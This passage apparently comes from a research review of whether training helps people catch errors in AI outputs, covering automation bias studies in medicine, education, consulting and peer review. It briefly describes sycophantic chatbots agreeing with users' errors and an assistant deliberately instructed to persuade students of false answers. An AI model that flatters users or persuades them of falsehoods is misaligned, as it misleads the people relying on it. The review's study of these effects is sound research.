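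Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. The score covers all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered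 scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

These doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show what the training changed because every doctor in it had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall instead of 14, the course halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

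It also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may have come from good advice helping doctors rather than bad advice hurting them. If doctors working alone would have scored 75%, for example, the flawed advice barely hurt them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study that did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered it to 61.7%.

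Qazi and colleagues wanted to measure the harm done by wrong advice, so it made sense to vary only the advice. To measure the effect of the training, they would have had to give all the doctors the same mixture of good and bad advice and randomly assign which of them took the course beforehand. Two related trials have the same gap because all their doctors were trained in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 doctors, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later test of a nudge, enrolled 72.

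### Whether any wrong advice would do the same

In a commentary on the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. If they are right, a misleading note from a senior colleague might have lowered the scores just as much, and the result is only weak evidence about AI in particular. Researchers can test this, too, by changing only the stated source of the information.

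In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) studied 265 doctors in the United States and Canada, of whom 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong in two cases chosen at random. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and half from an experienced radiologist.

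Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Wrong advice was much more harmful on some X-rays than others, particularly when the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors are already known to miss things.

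The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had written it, but this had no visible effect on their diagnoses. An employer could therefore be badly misled by judging a course on how sceptical people say they feel about AI afterwards.

These results support the objection but don't settle it. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the label. The doctors also read short, fixed advice, while a chatbot can produce a long argument for its answer. The label did affect the Greek teachers tested by Goulas and colleagues, though only for harsh marks. It had no effect on average on the managers tested by Wiles and colleagues.

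A test can also compare AI with an instrument instead of a colleague. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish doctors a test result for a urinary infection and varied whether it appeared to come from an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick. This comparison suits AI systems that replace an instrument better than those that write like a colleague.

On present evidence, most of the harm in the Qazi trial probably came from the advice being wrong, and little from doctors deferring to AI more than they would to a person. Researchers who want to make claims about automation bias need a comparison group that receives the same errors attributed to a person. The council doesn't need this group, because it wants fewer errors in its planning summaries whatever the reason staff miss them. It still has a reason to prefer a course that teaches people to check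 claims over one that only warns them about machines.

### Questions to ask about a training study

When researchers publicly register their plans before a trial begins, readers can more easily see whether the measure of success changed. The Qazi trial has two such records, with different scoring rules. In AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best final diagnosis earns 2 points. In MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, it earns 18, while each correct finding earns 1. Under the second rule, a doctor's overall "reasoning" score depends mostly on getting the final diagnosis right. The records also show that the researchers planned for 25 doctors per group but recruited 22, and that they required at least 10 hours of training, though the doctors had completed 20.

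None of this overturns the result, but anyone choosing a course based on a study should look for these details. The questions below apply to both published trials and training companies' own figures.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did chance decide who took the course and who didn't? | Practice, keenness or easier documents may explain the improvement. |
| Did the untrained group do something comparable in the meantime? | Extra attention or a reminder to be careful may have been enough. |
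| Did people judge correct outputs as well as wrong ones? | Nobody can tell whether they improved or just rejected more. |
| Does the study report false alarms, or d′ and c? | A higher catch rate may have cost more than it was worth. |
| Did the test include kinds of error that the course hadn't taught? | The gain may be limited to the examples in the course. |
| Did the researchers test people again weeks or months later? | The effect may have faded within days. |
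| Were there enough reviewers, and not only enough judgements? | A few unusually good or bad checkers may have decided the result. |
| Did the researchers fix the main measure in advance? | They may have picked the most flattering of several. |
| Did reviewers have to act on their doubts, as they do at work? | People may notice more errors and still let them through. |

The first and third questions matter most. A study needs an untrained group to show that the course caused any improvement, and it needs correct outputs to show that judgement improved. A study that fails on the later questions may still justify trying the course, provided the employer runs its own follow-up test.

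## Warnings and short courses on how AI fails

The usual AI training course explains how language models produce text, shows some of their mistakes and tells people to check what they read. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this kind of teaching because people often rely too heavily on language models without knowing how the output could be flawed. But most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 2% thought generative AI never does. To improve people's reviewing, a course has to help them work out which outputs are wrong.

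### A one-line warning

The shortest form of training is a one-sentence warning on the screen. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) recruited 186 fourth-year medical students and randomly selected some to see ChatGPT's standard reminder to check important information. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then received feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that supported the other diagnosis, and could switch. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

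The paper's title slightly overstates this result. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the feedback contained no error to catch. The students also ignored the feedback most of the time, so the warning had little to prevent.

More direct experiments haven't been much more encouraging. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to false AI answers and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. A standing disclaimer led people to accept wrong advice less often in some conditions, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. In another, Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI as a source without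 weakening the influence of particular false statements. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, urging people to be sceptical of AI advice on classifying shapes tended to make them do worse.

### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a longer text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read the full text and 17 to read only its introduction. The full text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it well. Students spent about four minutes reading it.

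The students then worked through eight maths and logic puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The wrong answers looked plausible but contained mistakes that a careful reader could find. In one puzzle, for example, a man believes his clock is fast, but GPT-4o's answer treats it as slow. Students decided whether to use each answer, and if they rejected it, they chose from four others.

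The table restates the results as catch rates and false alarm rates. The last three rows are calculated from the group averages.

| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Correct answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Right decisions about whether to use the answer | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
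| c | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The students who read the full text caught slightly more wrong answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and rejected almost twice as many correct ones. Overall, they made fewer right decisions. They seem to have been more suspicious but no better at judging the answers, and possibly worse.

Puppart and Aru doubt that explanation. They argue that a general distrust of ChatGPT should also have made students accept fewer wrong answers, which didn't clearly happen. But the study is too small to settle the point. Given its margin of error, the text could have cut the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by 13, a range that easily includes a fall as large as the 18-point rise in rejecting correct answers. That 18-point estimate is also uncertain, with a range from about 2 to 33.

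The students' later choices suggest that many of the catches were lucky, and that students often doubted ChatGPT without finding what was wrong with its answer. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then picked the right one only 22 times (32%). Guessing among four options would give 25%.

Taking longer didn't clearly help either. Students who spent more time on the wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru connect with slow, analytical thinking. But students who spent more time on the correct answers also tended to reject more of those. In any case, the full text didn't make students slower.

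The researchers excluded five students who had read the long text in under 30 seconds. This should have favoured the text, because it removed hasty readers only from the group that received it. The remaining readers felt better informed than the comparison group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not noticeably better informed about its limitations, which they may already have known.

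### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school for two hours. The pupils heard an explanation of how language models work and why they go wrong, then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. To practise, small groups received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of these exercises appeared in the later test.

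Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
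| Follow-up questions after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference is in the follow-up questions. Asking again after a vague answer gives a pupil a second chance at a good one, and pupils in the workshop group who did this more often also wrote better final answers.

It is less clear that the workshop made pupils better at recognising weak prompts. With the workshop, they accepted fewer weak prompts and slightly fewer good ones, but the difference between the two decreases could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from weak ones. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

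Judging the chatbot's answers matters more for a reviewer than judging prompts. Clerc and colleagues report that the workshop pupils judged answers more accurately. They base this on the finding that pupils were more likely to call an answer correct after a good prompt than after a weak one, and that this gap was wider in the workshop group. The wider gap would show better judgement if good prompts always produced correct answers and weak prompts always produced wrong ones.

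The researchers confirmed that the weak prompts tended to get poor answers. But they kept no record of the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so nobody can check whether the answer a particular pupil saw was right. If a weak prompt got a correct answer, a pupil who rightly accepted it would have made the group look less discerning. The gap could also have widened because workshop pupils trusted the answers to good prompts more, without rejecting any more bad ones. The study therefore can't establish what share of wrong answers pupils caught, and it doesn't show that the workshop raised that share.

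Rejecting a good output hurts some people's results more than others'. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it. Workshop pupils lost no points by doing the same, and their practice at writing prompts helps to explain why.

All these comparisons depend on the two groups being alike to begin with. Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so a class that was already good at science could account for some of the difference. They also analysed the pupils as if they were independent, even though classmates share teachers and lessons. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of the end-of-year schedule.

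### Courses tested on other skills

Three more courses from 2026 taught something close to error checking, but their studies didn't measure whether people caught more errors.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes an experiment that taught people about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for survival in imaginary emergencies, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after it. Everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy, then 32 people learned ways to counter it, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism, while the other 28 learned general prompting tips.

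The special training made GPT-4o less likely to put a user's wrong item in exactly the same position in its own ranking. It was still just as likely to include the wrong items somewhere, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The study measured whether the chatbot repeated users' errors, but not whether people noticed them. A course that led people to write better prompts could still help reviewers by leaving them fewer errors to find, but this study shows little sign of that. It also can't show what the general warning about sycophancy achieved, since both groups heard it.

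*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to persuasion. In its tutorial, LLMimic, people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the reply that would earn the higher reward. The researchers gave the tutorial to about half of 274 American adults and showed the others a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked each person to donate to a children's charity, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. No real money changed hands.

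People who had used LLMimic had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. About 32% of the comparison group agreed to the request for money without a cause, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%. But LLMimic users were also less likely to donate to the charity or accept the hotel recommendation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build resistance to both honest and manipulative requests, much as a lower criterion raises both catches and false alarms.

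The LLMimic study reports some signs of discernment. For example, among the people who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot. This is weak evidence because it compares only people who had already agreed, and declining to donate to a charity is not the same as catching an error.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical exercise that was closer to the reviewer's task. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The rankings of 65 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change in accuracy. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so a high rating did not indicate that the AI had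 helped.

The exercise measured the accuracy of the students' diagnoses, which depends on their own knowledge and the chatbot's answers as well as on whether they noticed its mistakes. Everyone had received the teaching, as in the Qazi trial of doctors, so the exercise can't show the lecture's effect.

### When people learn to use AI better

Many AI courses mainly teach prompting, which is writing instructions for a model. They can make people more productive, but getting an answer and judging it are different skills, and one large experiment suggests that the two can conflict. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 after a short overview of prompting.

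The researchers designed one of the tasks so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to solve a business case by comparing figures in a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60.0% of those with GPT-4 and the overview.

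Using GPT-4 clearly made consultants do worse on this task, but it is less certain that the overview added to the harm. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between the two kinds of task and the three conditions, each group had about 126 people, and a gap of 10.6 points between groups of that size falls slightly short of statistical significance. Nothing in the results suggests that the overview protected anyone. Consultants who had just learned how to get more from GPT-4 may have used it more, or expected more of it, on a task where it was wrong.

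By contrast, on creative product work that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI finished more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The business case alone is therefore not enough to call the training a failure. But employers can't assume that a prompting course will teach reviewers to catch errors.

### Telling reviewers where a model fails

Knowing that a particular model often gets percentages wrong, or leaves out how a survey chose its participants, is more useful to reviewers than a warning that AI makes mistakes, because the warning applies equally to every output. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions of such failures. They wanted each description to be short, to cover a common or serious failure, and to show people both when to doubt the AI and how to correct it. According to Blanchard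 and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three domains.

Teaching people where a model tends to fail might work better than a general warning. The hypothetical reviewer from the previous section has 20 wrong and 80 correct summaries to check. Suppose 25 of the 100 contain percentages, and the model gets 15 of those wrong but only 5 of the other 75. A reviewer who knows this can be more suspicious of the summaries with percentages and treat the rest as before.

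| | Wrong summaries rejected | Correct summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| More suspicious of every summary | 14 of 20 | 18 of 80 |
| More suspicious only of summaries with percentages | 13 of 20 | About 9 of 80 |

With the specific description, the reviewer makes nearly as many catches as with the general warning and raises half as many false alarms. The reviewer is no better than before at examining any single summary, so the rise in d′ over the whole batch, from 1.28 to about 1.58, comes entirely from knowing where to look harder.

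Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment that fits this pattern. Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and those people then accepted wrong advice less often. But Puppart and Aru also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), where a more general five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. General teaching can evidently work in some settings, though neither experiment used a modern chatbot.

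Descriptions of AI failures are only useful if the failures follow a pattern that a person can recognise. All eight of the Estonian puzzles came from the same contest and age category, and GPT-4o got half of them right. A warning to be careful with logic puzzles would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to reject. The patterns also change when the model changes. An organisation that teaches its reviewers a list of failures has to base the list on errors in its own AI outputs, and redo it after a major update. Otherwise reviewers will concentrate on the wrong places and may check less carefully where the new errors are.

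### What happened when a journal trained its reviewers

Journals had a similar problem long before chatbots, because peer reviewers miss many of the errors they are supposed to find in research papers before publication. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to attend a workshop, receive a self-teaching package or have no training. Over the following months, everyone reviewed the same three papers, each containing nine major errors that the researchers had planted. This is a better test of training than most of the AI studies, because it had an untrained group, known errors and a follow-up.

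In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) before training. On the second paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 (35%) and 2.96 (33%), while the untrained group found 2.13 (24%). The untrained reviewers did worse than at the start, probably because the second paper was harder. Without an untrained group for comparison, the gain from training would have looked like about half an error instead of nearly a whole one.

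Schroter and colleagues could no longer find a benefit six months after the training. Cochrane's later review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, gives averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, from 418 reviewers. The 3.25 is higher than either trained group scored on the second paper, so it probably comes from the third, and part of the gain may have lasted. Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate. By any of these figures, trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

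The trial also doesn't show whether training leads to false alarms, such as rejecting a sound paper, because every test paper had nine serious faults. On the second paper, 92% and 84% of reviewers in the two trained groups recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained. Rejection was reasonable given the faults. Reviewers need more than suspicion to name a specific planted error, but those who have become harsher will probably list more faults and so find more of the planted ones.

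### Knowledge of AI and confidence

A course on how AI works should raise people's AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of AI systems and their skill at using and judging them. But it might not make them better at judging their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated more.

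This doesn't show that AI courses make people overconfident, because nobody assigned these people to be literate or not. Some may have learned about AI because they were already confident with technology, and others may have become confident because AI had worked well for them on easier tasks. Other studies have found the opposite correlation. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who were very familiar with it. That doesn't prove overreliance either, since agreeing with an AI is sensible when it is right.

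Results from two of the courses give better reason to distrust questionnaires. The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01). The LLMimic tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who gave in to the chatbot and didn't explain the tutorial's effect.

### Why the results differ

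Part of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The French workshop seems to have succeeded and the Estonian text to have failed, but Clerc and colleagues counted follow-up questions, while Puppart and Aru counted how many wrong answers students accepted. The text might have led the Estonian students to question ChatGPT more if they had been able to. The French pupils might have accepted just as many wrong answers as their untrained schoolmates, had the study used answers known to be wrong.

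Practice may explain some of the remaining difference. The French pupils practised checking an answer and then acting on the result, and that behaviour changed the most. The Estonian students read about mistakes but never had to find one before the test. They seem to have been unable to locate the error in a plausible solution, and a description of how ChatGPT predicts text doesn't show how to do that.

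The content of the training may matter too. The BMJ reviewers studied how to appraise clinical trials, the kind of work they then had to check, and for a while they found more planted errors. The consultants learned how to get answers from GPT-4 and did no better at rejecting a bad one. Both results fit the idea that people mainly get better at what a course covers, but the trials differ in so many other ways that this is only a reasonable guess.

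None of these studies used the same set of outputs to compare a lesson with and without practice, or general and specific teaching of the same length. Length alone could explain much of the difference in results, since the French pupils were taught for about thirty times as long as the Estonian students.

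## Practice on known errors with feedback

Trainers can give people faulty AI outputs to check and then tell them what they overlooked. This shows people which mistakes they would miss, which reading about AI's mistakes doesn't do. The best evidence on whether such practice helps comes from older experiments in Berlin with an automated control system. All participants were told that the system could fail, but only some experienced a failure before the one used to test them.

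### Missing an alarm during training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring the procedure. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair.

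Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. At the same time, they had to record a reading once a minute and click quickly on a certain icon whenever it appeared.

On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults without the aid. On the second day they learned to use it, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

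The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, so everyone first saw it work reliably. It then raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only warned | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in time | 80% | 18.2% |
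| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were very small. The figures for the first missed alarm are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. A difference that large would still be very unlikely to occur by chance.

By the second missed alarm, the warned group had almost caught up with the trained group, probably because most of them had just missed a real fault and seen the consequences. They learned about as much from that one failure on the job as the others had learned from training. But training let students make the mistake before it mattered, which is an important advantage if the first missed fault could injure someone.

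The training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% of them followed it, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. On average, students in both groups had been opening only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Everyone had faced two missed alarms during the test, and half had faced two more in training. They had learned to watch the system when there was no alarm, but not to check the aid's diagnoses when there was one.

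Bahner and colleagues point out that this is reasonable, since every diagnosis had been right until then and it makes sense to distrust only the part of a system that has failed. But it means that practice on one kind of failure may leave people unprepared for others. Reviewers who practise only on invented sources might get better at finding those and still accept a summary that leaves out how a survey chose its participants. The experiment can't show how far this applies to written text, because the simulation's alarms and diagnoses were clearly separate functions, whereas the faults in a summary all appear in the same paragraph.

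### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which students encountered wrong diagnoses from the aid during training. Those students later cross-checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the system more often when there was no alarm. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence, but it mirrors the result for missed alarms.

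*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two of the Berlin experiments from 2008. In the experiment that used wrong diagnoses in training, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, compared with about 75% in the experiment that used missed alarms. The practice may not account for the whole difference, because the 21% includes people who had only received the warning, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

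*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment that allows a fairer comparison. In it, 88 engineering students were in charge of the same kind of simulated spacecraft. All had passed a test of finding faults without help, and had been told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last, wrong diagnosis.

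| | Had not met a wrong diagnosis before | Had met one at the start |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who followed the first wrong diagnosis soon learned it was wrong because the alarm light stayed red after their repair, so no teacher had to explain the error.

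Encountering one failure seems to have cut the error rate by more than three quarters, but only 11 people made the mistake. One more error in the group that had encountered a failure would have made the difference statistically doubtful. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because it agrees with the earlier experiments' findings about checking.

The experience also made people check more, and the effect lasted for at least the two hours or so of the longer sessions. Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as thoroughly even then. Asking them how much they trusted the aid would therefore have wrongly suggested that the effect had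 worn off.

Neither Berlin paper reports how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. False alarms are less of a concern here than with a general warning, because these students looked at more evidence rather than just becoming more doubtful, and the evidence confirmed the diagnosis when it was right. The extra checks added no detectable time, but each one was only a mouse click. Checking a legal citation takes much more effort, so reviewers might give up the habit sooner.

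### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Some students opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. In the 2008 experiment with missed alarms, they made up about a fifth of those who followed it. To find out why, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked what the student had seen.

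Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the relevant readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the reading showed it was much too low. Only one student knew the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student couldn't give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

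Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", meaning that the students kept checking but stopped taking in the results. However, the questions came after the decision, so some students may instead have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it in a way that fit their choice. Five people are too few to show how common either problem is.

Still, a reviewer who opened the source may not have checked the output against it. A reviewer of the library summary could have the survey table on screen, see a column of percentages and approve the false 70%. Practice that rewards people for opening the right document wouldn't prevent this. A trainer could ask reviewers to write down the figure they found in the source before they say whether the summary is correct. This would at least show who had read the source.

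### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey, who wrote the review with Raja Parasuraman, also co-authored the Berlin experiments, so the two can't have overlooked this line of research.

Part of the disagreement is about what "prevent" means. In Berlin, practice greatly reduced errors, but nearly a fifth of the students who had practised with missed alarms still failed to notice the next one. So training won't be enough for an organisation that needs somebody to catch every error.

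The experiments also support the review's conclusion about instructions. Every student was warned and told to cross-check, but most of those who received nothing more missed the first silent fault.

The review also says that "simple practice" doesn't overcome complacency, which it links to having several tasks that compete for attention. More hours with a system that works well would probably not help, since they give people no reason to check. But practice that included failures helped the Berlin students, even though they had three tasks to do at once. The review's statement therefore doesn't justify skipping training, though it is a sound warning against relying on training alone.

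All the evidence for practice comes from one laboratory, one simulation and young engineers who took the test within hours of the training. The second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues appears to be the 2010 experiment again, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The diagnoses were also unusually easy to check. Most took only two to four readings to verify, and the students had spent hours learning which ones to open. Someone who reviews a summary of an unfamiliar report may not know where to find the deciding evidence.

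### Feedback and trust in a wrong assistant

Students in the simulation quickly found out when they had made a mistake, but a person who accepts a false statement from a chatbot may never learn that it was false. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

In the largest of them, 420 American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then received advice on five of them. About half discussed each of the five with an AI assistant based on GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The rest saw only a one-line hint.

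The assistant argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. Some students were told the correct answer after each question and others were not. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the assistant gave up their correct answer.

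| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (48% versus 38%), though the difference could easily be chance.

During the first four questions, when the assistant disagreed with them, students without feedback switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. They resisted about half of the false answers but didn't become more wary of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

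The same could happen at work. A reviewer who changes an odd-looking figure and moves on may treat the next output as before. If a colleague confirms that the figure was wrong, the reviewer has a reason to look harder at the rest.

Feedback also did harm in one condition. Students who learned four times that the assistant was right fell for its false claim more often (67%) than students who got no feedback (38%). With about 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A practice session made up mostly of correct outputs could likewise make reviewers less careful.

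In both cases, feedback taught students how much to trust the assistant, but not how to judge its claims. The first experiment shows this more clearly because the assistant's last answer was true for some students and false for others. All 123 students received feedback, and the last question was one they felt unsure about. An assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of the students who used it, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. But across all groups, students accepted 82% of the false claims and 76% of the true ones. They were right 51% of the time before the last conversation and 47% after it.

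Students did better when they knew more, and feedback about the assistant can't supply that knowledge. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that people who were very confident in a correct answer were harder to persuade than people who were equally confident in a wrong one. Among those who had been unsure, whether the claim was true made almost no difference.

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary mistakes. The assistant was instructed to persuade people and always disagreed with them on the last question, whereas an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong percentage in a summary, involves no attempt to persuade. The students also had no money at stake. On the other hand, the assistant's visible disagreement showed them where to think harder, and a reviewer of a long summary gets no such signal.

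### Telling AI-made text from human writing

Researchers have more often used feedback to train people in a different skill, recognising whether a person or an AI system made something. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short passages from many kinds of writing and chose the human-written passage in each pair. Both passages continued the same original text, one in the author's own words and the other in GPT-4o's.

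People who were told after each pair whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a separate group who saw their results only at the end. Only the group with feedback after each pair improved during the experiment, which suggests that they were learning.

Participants who got feedback seem to have learned mainly by giving up wrong ideas. People tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when this assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high, so people were relying on the assumption less. A few participants without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they were following a mistaken rule and had no feedback to correct it.

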